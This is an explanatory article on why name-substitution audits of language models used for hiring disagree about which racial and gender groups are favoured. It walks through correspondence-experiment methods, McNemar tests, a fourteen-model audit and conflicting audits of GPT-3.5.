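# Why Name Audits of Language Models Disagree About Which Groups Are Favoured

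## How a name audit works and what its result means

A name audit tests a language model for bias. The auditor gives the model the same text several times, such as a job application, changing only the personal name, and compares the answers. Researchers have run such audits since 2023, many of them on hiring, with conflicting results. Some report that models favour White or male names, others that models favour Black or female names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) already noted this conflict in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

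### The experiment on human employers

Name audits of language models copy the design of correspondence experiments, in which researchers send matched applications under different names to real employers and count the replies. Employers see far more of an applicant than any survey records, so a difference in outcomes between Black and White workers in survey data could always reflect something the survey missed. Researchers rule out that explanation by inventing the applicants and assigning the names at random.

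For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two name groups that advance to an interview. In this study it was 3.20 points in favour of White names.

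The same data are less uniform when broken down by advertisement. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the White names and 3.5% favoured the Black names. Chance explains part of this favouring, since each employer saw only a few résumés, but the 3.20-point gap is the net result of decisions that went in both directions.

Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The paper reports an average gap of about 2.1 points, though some later work on language models cites 1.6 points for this experiment. People apparently made these decisions. In TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*,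 Kline called it "extremely unlikely" that any automated screen was using the names.

Male and female names did equally well on average because companies that favoured men offset companies that favoured women. The gender gap varied widely among companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and statistical tests indicated that some companies disfavoured women and others disfavoured men. For race, the data were compatible with every company favouring White names at least weakly, some much more than others.

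### Moving the design to a language model

To audit a model, a researcher puts it in the employer's role. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) closely follows the 2022 field experiment, while Gaebler and colleagues use real application files. Together, the two studies give a fair idea of the procedure.

1. The auditor fixes the text. Gao and colleagues invented candidate profiles with schools, past employers and an age, and matched them to 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, four pairs of candidates to a posting. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and removed the names and other hints of race or gender.
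2. The auditor draws names from lists. Gao and colleagues reused the lists from the two field experiments. Gaebler and colleagues took theirs from North Carolina voter records, with twenty full names for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and changed pronouns and titles to match. They also asked the models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant. In most cases the answer agreed with the intended group more than 90% of the time.
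3. The auditor writes the prompt and settles the form of the answer. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, yes or no. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a summary of the candidate and then a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.
4. The auditor runs every version. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At zero the model takes the likeliest word each time, and Gao and colleagues, who used that setting, treat one answer per profile as enough. At higher settings the same prompt can produce different answers, and the auditor has to repeat it and average.
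5. The auditor compares the answers between name groups, across thousands of pairs.

A name audit of a language model is in one respect a better experiment than the original audits of employers, because the two applications can be identical apart from the name. A model that is given each application in a fresh conversation has no memory of the other version. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so field researchers send different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences.

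A name audit of a language model involves no real employer making a real decision, so the researcher chooses the job description, the role the model plays, the instructions and any warning about discrimination. These choices make up the prompt framing, which is everything in the prompt except the candidate's materials. Two audits can use the same model and names but differ in every part of the framing.

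### Reading the numbers

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs. The model's answer is yes to both versions in 500 pairs and no to both in 430. In 40 pairs only the version with the White-associated name gets a yes, and in the remaining 30 only the version with the Black-associated name does. The yes rate is therefore 54% for White-associated names and 53% for Black-associated names, a callback gap of 1 percentage point in favour of White-associated names.

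That figure equals (40 − 30) / 1,000. It comes entirely from the 70 discordant pairs, in which two applications that differ only in the name receive different decisions; the 930 pairs with matching answers add nothing to it. The evidence of racial bias is the imbalance between 40 and 30. A single discordant pair is weak evidence, because almost any change of wording can change the decision in a borderline case, and two White-associated names would presumably produce some discordant pairs as well.

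Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, to check whether such an imbalance could easily be due to chance. With b discordant pairs in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and values above about 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. Here it is 81/70, or about 1.2, which is not significant. If the names had no systematic effect, an imbalance at least this large would occur in roughly 28% of audits.

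Other invented results with the same gap fare quite differently:

| Pairs | Yes only under the White-associated name | Yes only under the Black-associated name | Gap favouring White-associated names | Test statistic | Probability by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 1 point | 1.2 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1 point | 8.1 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 300 | 1 point | 14.0 | 0.02% |

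Direction (who gets the better outcome) and size (by how much) are the same in every row. Only statistical significance (how confidently one can rule out luck) changes. People often confuse these. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap in favour of White names of 3.26 points among women and 3.04 points among men. The gaps were nearly the same size, but the first was highly significant and the second just missed significance at the 5% level. They had sent over three times as many résumés with women's names. It would be a mistake to conclude from the second result that employers treated Black and White men alike.

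In audits of models the opposite mistake is the likelier one. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs per model, enough for a gap well under 1 point to pass the test, and "significant" at that scale can describe a very small effect. Significance also bears on what counts as a disagreement. If one audit reports half a point in favour of White-associated names and another half a point in favour of Black-associated names, and luck could explain both, the two audits have not yet contradicted each other. (The usual tests assume independent pairs, which four pairs built on one posting are not. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings to get their margins of error.)

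The apparent size of a gap also depends on the scale, so two studies can find similar gaps in percentage points but very different ratios. In the 2004 experiment, the gap of 3.20 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names, because callbacks were rare. In the 2022 experiment, the gap of 2.1 points meant only 9% more, because employers contacted almost a quarter of all applicants.

Audits that ask for ratings need another measure, the standardised score difference, which is the difference between the average scores of two name groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If Black-associated names average 4.10 on a five-point scale, White-associated names average 4.05, and the standard deviation is 0.50, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations in favour of Black-associated names. We can't convert this into a callback gap unless we know the minimum score an employer would require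 for an interview. If everyone who scores 4 or higher gets an interview, score changes between 4 and 5 don't affect who gets one.

Papers use plus and minus signs differently, so the signs can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the White rate, so a positive number favours White-associated names. Gaebler and colleagues use positive numbers for results that favour women and minorities.

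### What else a name signals

A name is a poor label for race or gender, because parents of different classes and generations also choose different names.

In the New York birth records reported in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017), 91.8% of children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari have Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis's survey respondents were also less likely to recognise as Black the names that educated Black mothers favour, such as Jalen and Nia, than names like DaShawn and Tanisha. An auditor who picks names for the clearest racial signal will therefore tend to pick names that also signal a lower social class. By Gaddis's count, only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a distinctive name.

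People infer social class from racially distinctive names. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked 11,530 respondents about 1,000 names across five surveys. Respondents rated people with Black names lower in education, income and social class than people with White names. In the fifth survey, respondents were told what degree the person held, as they would be by a résumé, and they still placed people with Black names in a lower class. The difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

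The field experiments found little evidence that employers act on the class signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether, within each race and gender group, names whose bearers had less educated mothers drew fewer callbacks. If anything, those names drew more, although the check was rough, with about 200 résumés per female name and 70 per male name. Unfamiliar names did not do systematically worse either. Kline and colleagues, with a far larger sample, also could not detect any difference in callbacks between individual first names within a race and gender group.

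Both findings are about human recruiters, though, so they need testing before anyone applies them to a model. A model has processed many of these names in a great deal of text, and its associations may not match those of a personnel manager in Chicago. One such association is age. The two field experiments used names common among people born between 1974 and 1979, and Gao and colleagues reused those lists. Because that audit's Black and White names come from the same generation, age should not distort the comparison between them, but it may well distort a comparison with an audit whose names come from a different source.

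A name audit also misses bias based on other information in an application. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could infer applicants' demographics accurately even after the researchers had removed names and pronouns. A model could ignore names, show a gap of zero in the audit, and still give lower scores to applicants whose group it inferred from the rest of the file.

### How training can push either way

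A model's response to a name comes from its training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It picks up grammar and facts, along with associations between names, occupations and judgements of people, including whatever prejudice the writing contains. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to make it useful and acceptable to users. This includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and safety fine-tuning, which teaches it to avoid harmful or discriminatory output.

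The two stages could work against each other. A model trained on text from a society whose employers favour White names might learn the same preference. Safety fine-tuning might then weaken it, remove it, or overshoot and produce the opposite one. Gaebler and colleagues consider this fine-tuning key to preventing openly discriminatory answers, but say it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Developers also change their training between versions, so two models sold under the same brand may favour different groups.

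## A fourteen-model audit in which the direction changed after 2023

If the direction of bias depends on which version of a model an auditor tests, many of the apparently conflicting results are compatible. The main evidence for this comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran the same audit on fourteen models from eight providers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-associated and male names. No later model showed a significant gap in favour of White-associated or male names, and most favoured Black-associated and female names.

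Every model got the same 24,024 pairs of candidates with the same yes-or-no prompt. The prompt gave only the candidate's profile, the employer, job title, location and posting date. It didn't describe the job or say how selective to be. Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Gao and colleagues switched this off in the GPT-5 model they tested.

The audit uses the same names, jobs and wording for every model, so these can't by themselves explain why the models' results differ. This makes it more informative about model versions than any comparison of separately published audits.

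### How 1,396 pairs produce the headline

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the pairs. In 953 of the remaining 1,396 pairs, only the candidate with the White-associated name got a yes, and in the other 443 only the candidate with the Black-associated name did. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-associated names.

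McNemar's test in effect compares that split with 1,396 coin tosses, which would produce about 698 results in each direction, give or take about 19. The actual count was 953, or 255 more than expected. The test statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, well above the threshold of 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A model can have far more discordant pairs and still pass. GPT-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had 2,803 of them, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. The statistic is therefore about 0.5, which Gao and colleagues count as no gap. But the model's yes answers were inconsistent. It said yes to only 13% of candidates, and the counts imply that nearly half of those yes answers had a no for the same profile under the other name.

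Some of these flips may have nothing to do with names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that a model can answer identical prompts differently even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues report no control in which the same profile is submitted twice under the same name, so we cannot tell how many of the 2,803 pairs are noise. Random noise would increase the number of discordant pairs but would not create a lean towards one group.

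GPT-3.5-turbo was at the other extreme and accepted 91% of candidates. Gao and colleagues write that it reproduces the gap that field experiments found among human employers. Its gap is close in size to the one in the 2022 experiment, but the match means little because those employers were far more selective. Rejection rates are more informative for a model this lenient. It rejected roughly 10% of the candidates with Black-associated names and 8% of those with White-associated names.

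### The thirteen later models

The table gives the gaps in percentage points and the release dates Gao and colleagues list. "None" means the difference was not significant. An asterisk marks a result that loses significance after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Release | Yes rate (race run) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for male names |
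| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | none | 5.80 for female names |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for female names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for female names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for female names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | none | 0.53 for female names |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 0.37 for Black names* | none |
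| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | none | 0.68 for female names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for female names |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 0.40 for Black names* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for female names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | none | none |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for female names* |
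| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for female names |

(The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like a slip, since Anthropic released that model in October 2025. The split between 2023 and later models is unaffected.)

Gao and colleagues compared the male and female versions of each profile twice, once with White-associated names and once with Black-associated names, which gave 48,048 gender pairs per model. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gap in the table. It advanced only the female version in 3,926 pairs and only the male version in 1,137, a difference of 5.80 percentage points. Because the model advanced a quarter of all candidates, this means that women advanced about 26% more often than men with the same profile.

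Even if no model has any bias, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. Gao and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A race gap then counts as reliable only if the probability of chance alone producing one at least as large is below 0.36%. This probability is too high for Gemini-2.5-flash (4.1%) and Grok-4.1-fast (1.9%) on race, and for Gemma-4-31B (2.3%) under the equivalent threshold on gender. After the correction, seven later models favour Black-associated names and six show no reliable race gap. On gender, nine favour female names and three show no reliable gap.

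So "reversal" describes about half of the later models on race. But all thirteen lean towards Black-associated names, if only slightly in the models without a significant gap, and that would be very unlikely if each model leaned at random. The models are not fully independent, since they were all tested on the same names and trained on much of the same text. But GPT-3.5-turbo was tested on those names too and leaned the other way, so the choice of names alone probably doesn't explain the agreement.

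### Whether the direction follows the generation

The audit shows that the choice of model can change the direction of bias. Gao and colleagues also link the change to model generations, but the panel is badly unbalanced for testing that claim, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only earlier model and the other thirteen are later. Anything peculiar to GPT-3.5-turbo, including its tendency to answer yes for nearly everyone, therefore looks in this table like a general feature of 2023 models.

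Comparing models from one developer helps somewhat, because it holds the provider fixed. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-associated names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-associated names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured male names by 1.92 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured female names by 1.85 points, and GPT-5.4-mini again showed no gap. This is the only sequence in the panel that starts in 2023, so all the within-family evidence for a reversal comes from it.

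Meta's two Llama models came out four months apart. The first has a gap of 3.01 points for Black-associated names, and the second doesn't. Gao and colleagues suggest that size may matter here, since the first has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the second has 70 billion. But the gap doesn't consistently shrink with size across the panel. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, favours Black-associated names by 1.04 points. In Anthropic's pair, the gap for female names shrank from 5.80 points to 0.41, while the race gap, if anything, grew.

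Many of the models are also the small, cheap versions in their families, as names like "mini", "Haiku" and "flash" indicate. The panel has no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This selection is reasonable for studying hiring, because an employer might well choose a cheap model to screen thousands of applications, but it gives little evidence of how larger models of the same generation would behave.

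Using a single prompt makes the models easier to compare, but it also means that every result in the table holds for one way of asking. The question set no standard for a yes, and the models applied very different ones, with yes rates from 13% to 91%. A name can only change a decision that is already close, and because the standards differ so much, the close decisions involve different candidates in each model. Comparing the sizes of the gaps is therefore risky, and a different prompt might change some of the directions.

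A name and a date can leave it unclear exactly which model was tested. Lippens, in *Computer says 'no'* (2023), used OpenAI's frozen copy of GPT-3.5 from 13 June 2023 so that others could repeat the experiment. Gao and colleagues give only the name GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is unclear which version they used. Their results for GPT-oss-120b give reason for similar caution. The model answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race run and 45% in the gender run, although the prompt should have been the same, and the paper does not explain the difference.

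Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit result lasts by running the same audit three times over 13 months. Models from five providers decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed by name and university. Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available under its original name a year later. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors of the other models favoured the same group as their predecessors, but by a different amount. This shows that a new version of a model can favour the same group as the old one, though it doesn't refute a reversal on race, because a university is a different cue from a personal name.

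### Other audits across versions

No one seems to have directly replicated the fourteen-model audit yet, but several other studies address one half of its claim or the other.

The best comparison for the early models is *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), in which Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues followed the GPT, Llama, Mistral and Yi families through twelve versions. They inserted different names and colleges into real résumés, and each model scored the résumés from 1 to 10 against job descriptions from 40 occupations. For each occupation, Iso and colleagues fitted a regression that sets weak effects to zero, and they counted the occupations in which gender or race still had an effect.

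No GPT model from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o showed a clear race or gender bias. In the first Llama model, gender affected scores in about 60% of occupations and race in about 80%, while Llama 3 showed almost no such effects. Mistral's biases persisted into its latest version. The Llama family changed over time, but its early biases don't resemble those of GPT-3.5-turbo in the later audit. The first Llama model favoured women on average. In occupations with few White workers, it favoured Hispanic candidates over White ones by about 0.3 points and marked Asian candidates down by about 0.2.

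Neither result is decisive. A method that discards weak effects could easily miss a gap as small as the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the first Llama model could barely distinguish a suitable résumé from an unsuitable one. Still, if 2023 models as a group favoured White men, the pattern should have appeared here, and it didn't. Audits of GPT-3.5 have also produced conflicting results, and *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes the wider literature as contradictory even for the same models.

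The support is better for recent models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers six models from several developers on three tasks. Every gender bias it detected favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias it detected favoured the minority group. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona asked ten models from 2025 or later to choose between two candidates, and the models tended to prefer Black and female applicants.

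The direction of gender bias is less consistent outside hiring. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The models attributed stereotyped phrases to a man or a woman and judged moral dilemmas in which someone is sacrificed. Some favoured men and others favoured women, despite being released around the same time.

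Vohra and Ravikiran come closest to checking the hiring result itself. They cite the reversal and tested five current models, including the same Qwen3.5-397B, with a yes-or-no question at temperature zero. The pooled callback gap between Black-associated and White-associated names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero and rules out an average gap as large as 1 point. When the models rated candidates from 1 to 5, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher, but the difference was not significant after correction. For Qwen3.5 alone, the rating advantage was 0.03 standard deviations, also not clearly different from zero.

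The two audits used different names, profiles and prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve hiring profiles. Their yes-or-no result also pools five models, four of which Gao and colleagues did not test. Qwen3.5 could quite possibly favour Black-associated names by 1.04 points under one prompt and by very little under another. It is doubtful, though, that the model would show a gap of that size wherever it is used.

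### The explanation Gao and colleagues propose

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training overcorrected a preference learned from pretraining text. They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo still had this preference, later models went past neutral, and better training then brought the newest models closer to neutral. They present this as a hypothesis that fits their results, but they did not test it. Comparing the fourteen models does not isolate the effect of post-training, because all of them had already been through it, and pretraining data, size and much else also changed between versions.

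The last step of the account has the least support. It rests mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, while GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-associated names. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) used a different task, in which models invented 10,000 people each, and measured how strongly traits such as name and ethnicity were associated with occupation, education and social class. The average score fell from 0.80 in GPT-3.5 to 0.68 in GPT-4o, then rose to 0.95 in GPT-5. The score measures the strength of stereotyped associations, not which group benefits, so it can't confirm or refute a reversal, but it gives no sign that models are moving steadily towards neutrality.

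Gao and colleagues also cite a positive correlation between the race and gender gaps across models as evidence of a common cause. If a single kind of training pushed models towards both Black-associated and female names, models with a larger gap on one should tend to have a larger gap on the other. The paper reports no coefficient, but the value calculated from its table is about 0.31 for the thirteen models with both results (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo.

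The correlation therefore comes from a single model. Among the later models, Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest race gap and a modest gender gap. Most later models favour both groups, which a common cause could explain, but the size of one gap does not predict the size of the other.

A proper test would hold the model fixed and change only the training. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which raises the same suspicion of overcorrection, suggests comparing a base model (pretrained only) with its post-trained version. Bone and colleagues made that comparison for their ten models, and the average shift towards Black applicants depended almost entirely on two of them.

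## Audits of GPT-3.5 that reached different directions

Audits of GPT-3.5 disagree about which groups it favours, so the model version alone does not decide which group benefits. Several teams audited it in 2023 and 2024, when it was OpenAI's most widely available model. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White and male names. Other audits found that it favoured female and minority names, that it penalised Black men but not Black women, or that it showed no bias by race or gender. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so these results are useful for comparing audits but are weak evidence of what an employer would get today.

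Two audits of "GPT-3.5" may have tested slightly different models, because OpenAI offered it as a series of fixed versions, or snapshots. These included gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (June 2023), gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 (November 2023) and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (January 2024).

### Two audits that favoured women

Gaebler and colleagues used the 0125 snapshot. Each of their 801 files contained a real résumé and the transcript of a recorded video interview, and the prompt also described the requirements of the teaching post. They made eight versions of every file, one for each combination of race and gender, or 6,408 in all. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random, so that a women's college or a historically Black college could not reveal the applicant's gender or race.

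GPT-3.5 rated female names moderately higher than male names, and Black, Hispanic and Asian names moderately higher than White names. It was about average among the eight models in the audit. The other seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, showed broadly the same pattern, although the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly recombined work histories, degrees and skills from 25,000 real résumés. Each invented résumé got only one name, so the audit relies on random assignment, as the field experiments did. Each of the four groups had about 90,000 résumés.

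The model scored each résumé from 0 to 100, and résumés with female names averaged 0.45 points more than those with male names. The two audits agree on gender, contradicting Gao and colleagues, but seem to disagree on race. An and colleagues found that résumés with Black names scored 0.07 points lower than those with White names, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

### Opposite race gaps for women and men

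That 0.07 is the average of two much larger gaps in opposite directions. The table shows each group's score relative to White men, after An and colleagues' statistical controls.

| | Black names | White names | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.379 higher | 0.223 higher | 0.156 in favour of Black women |
| Men | 0.303 lower | baseline | 0.303 in favour of White men |

GPT-3.5 gives Black men lower scores than White men but Black women higher scores than White women, and these differences partly cancel in the overall race gap. Because half the résumés had women's names and half had men's, the overall gap should be about (0.303 − 0.156) / 2, or 0.074 points in favour of White names, which is the figure An and colleagues report. Anyone who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that GPT-3.5 barely responds to race. The gender gap of 0.45 points is also an average, of 0.68 points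 among Black names and 0.22 points among White names.

The mix of men's and women's names can therefore decide which group appears favoured in an audit. On these numbers, an audit using only women's names would find a bias in favour of Black names, and one using only men's names would find the opposite. With two women's names for every man's, the two gaps would cancel almost exactly. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent more than three times as many women's résumés as men's, and an audit of GPT-3.5 with that mix would have found a slight advantage for Black names.

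This also makes the conflict with Gaebler and colleagues less clear-cut. They estimated race and gender as separate effects, so their race result is an average over men and women too. It could include a penalty for Black men that was outweighed by a gain for Black women.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a difference of 0.3 points out of 100 is roughly what we would see if 6% of Black men's résumés dropped by one five-point step and the rest kept their scores. About 35% of candidates scored at least 80. An and colleagues calculated that with a cut-off at that score, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men with similar résumés. White women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely.

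The team later ran the same design on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a VoxDev article by the researchers, reports that all four favoured women. It is inconsistent about Black men, saying in one place that most of the models scored them below White men and in another that all five did. On either reading, five models from four developers gave similar results under one design, while GPT-3.5 gave conflicting results under different designs. This is evidence against the idea that the model version determines which groups are favoured.

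### What changing the prompt and hiding the names did

Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to test whether their result depended on details of the set-up. They had GPT-4 produce four rewordings of the prompt by translating it into a foreign language and back. They also dropped the request for a summary, left out the interview transcripts, and added an instruction to follow federal guidelines against employment discrimination. In case the model was matching teachers to pupils, they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The gaps varied somewhat, in many cases by no more than sampling error would produce, but the model still favoured female and minority names.

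An and colleagues' result was similarly robust. Their basic prompt gave only the job title, and the pattern held when they added a full job posting, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

Location seemed to matter in An and colleagues' audit. The advantage for women was larger on résumés from California and New York than on those from Florida, Georgia and Texas, and the penalty for Black men seemed larger in those last three states. An and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to a state's politics, but they treat the evidence as only suggestive because they had just five states. Gaebler and colleagues found no comparable effect when they switched from Texas to West Virginia.

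These checks make it unlikely that either result was due to the particular wording of the prompts, but they cover a limited range. Gaebler and colleagues always asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and always for a teaching post.

The study also examined GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants under their own names, using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. US regulators treat a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign. Here too, the direction depended on the cut-off. If only applicants rated 5 advanced, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants, and women did better than men. If a 4 was enough, White applicants did better and the genders were nearly equal. If a 3 was enough, there was little difference by race or gender. With only 801 applicants, the estimates are imprecise.

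Gaebler and colleagues then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the files, and the ratios barely changed. Most of the differences between the real groups therefore probably came from the applicants' experience or from remaining clues to their group. An employer who hid the names from GPT-3.5 might see almost no change in the share of each group that gets through.

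### An adjustment that produces a preference for White names

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, report a bias in the other direction. They tested the 1106 snapshot on ten occupations, with one résumé for each, and used 32 names, four for each combination of race and gender. They chose names that people were about equally likely to see as working class or middle class. In three separate prompts, they asked the model to rate the résumé, to say how likely it would be to interview the candidate, and to say how likely it would be to hire them, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They repeated each combination of occupation, name and prompt 50 times, which gave 48,000 scores.

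Under the rating prompt, White names scored 0.91 points higher than Black names, 0.75 higher than Hispanic names and 1.14 higher than Asian names, and all three differences were statistically significant. No racial difference was significant under the interview or hiring prompts. Gender made no significant difference under any prompt, though the disadvantage for women under the interview prompt was close to significant.

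One change of wording seems to have been enough to make a preference for White names appear or disappear. However, the 0.91 points are the predicted advantage of a White name over a Black name in an occupation with equal numbers of White and Black workers, not the difference between the two groups' average scores. This is because Armstrong and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for how common each racial group is in the occupation. The model already has separate terms for the occupations, so the adjustment variable can only be the share of workers who belong to the applicant's own group.

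The equal-share comparison extrapolates well beyond the data, because none of the ten occupations has close to equal shares. White workers make up between 55% and 86% of each, and Black workers between 4% and 36%.

We can undo the adjustment using the published figures. On average, White workers' share of these occupations is about 59 percentage points higher than Black workers' share. Under the rating prompt, each extra point of share lowers the predicted score by 0.014, which lowers the White names' scores by about 0.83 points relative to the Black names' scores. The unadjusted gap between White and Black men's names under this prompt must therefore have been about 0.91 − 0.83, or 0.08 points in favour of White names. The same calculation gives a gap of under 0.2 points for the interview and hiring prompts, for women as well as men.

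So this audit isn't strong evidence that GPT-3.5 favoured White names over Black names. Its scores are closer to no difference, and Armstrong and colleagues describe the differences as very small. The adjustment might make sense for testing whether the model follows occupational stereotypes, but it doesn't show which candidate would have received the higher score.

The same names had clearer effects when the task was to write a résumé. Armstrong and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 snapshot only a name and asked for a résumé for a job in the United States, ten times per name. Among White names, women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's. Of the 80 résumés for Asian names, 15 included work and education in Asia, while no résumé for a Black or White name mentioned work or education abroad. GPT-3.5 evidently associated the names with different backgrounds, though these associations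 hardly affected its scores when it was given a complete résumé.

### Ranking candidates against each other

Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti asked GPT-3.5 to rank résumés instead of scoring them. It ranked them 1,000 times and favoured some groups strongly enough to fail standard benchmarks for job discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* criticises the test and quotes its method at length.

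For each of four jobs, the journalists had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name from a different group and shuffled the order before asking for a ranking. The 800 names they drew on, 100 per group, came from public records, according to the Online News Association's *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*.

A model with no preference would rank each group first about 12.5% of the time. In this audit, GPT-3.5's preferences depended on the job, even though the names and the form of question stayed the same. The Business of Fashion reported that for a financial analyst, it ranked Black names first least often, while Asian women and White men typically did better. For a human resources specialist, the journalists found that it seldom put men first and was nearly twice as likely to choose a Hispanic woman as a man from any of the four groups.

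Lerner's main objection is that Bloomberg did not test for statistical significance. Lerner applied a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ from their expected values by more than would be expected by chance. For GPT-3.5, the differences were significant for the financial analyst and the human resources specialist, but not for the software engineer or the retail manager. For GPT-4, the differences were not significant for any of the four jobs.

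Lerner's article nevertheless says there was "no evidence of racial bias" in Bloomberg's data, though its own results for GPT-3.5 contradict this. Lerner runs interviewing.io, which offers interview practice and introduces engineers to employers, and so has a commercial interest in the failings of automated screening. The non-significant results are also weaker evidence than they seem. With 1,000 rankings, each group's count typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so the test could easily miss a preference of one percentage point. Lerner concedes that a larger sample might show a bias.

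The two accounts conflict on the software engineer job. Bloomberg reported that GPT ranked Black women first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most successful group. This implies that the most successful group ranked first about 17% of the time, and in 1,000 rankings a share that high would be significant on its own. Lerner found no significant difference for this job with either model. The two accounts may describe different sets of rankings, or one of the figures may be wrong.

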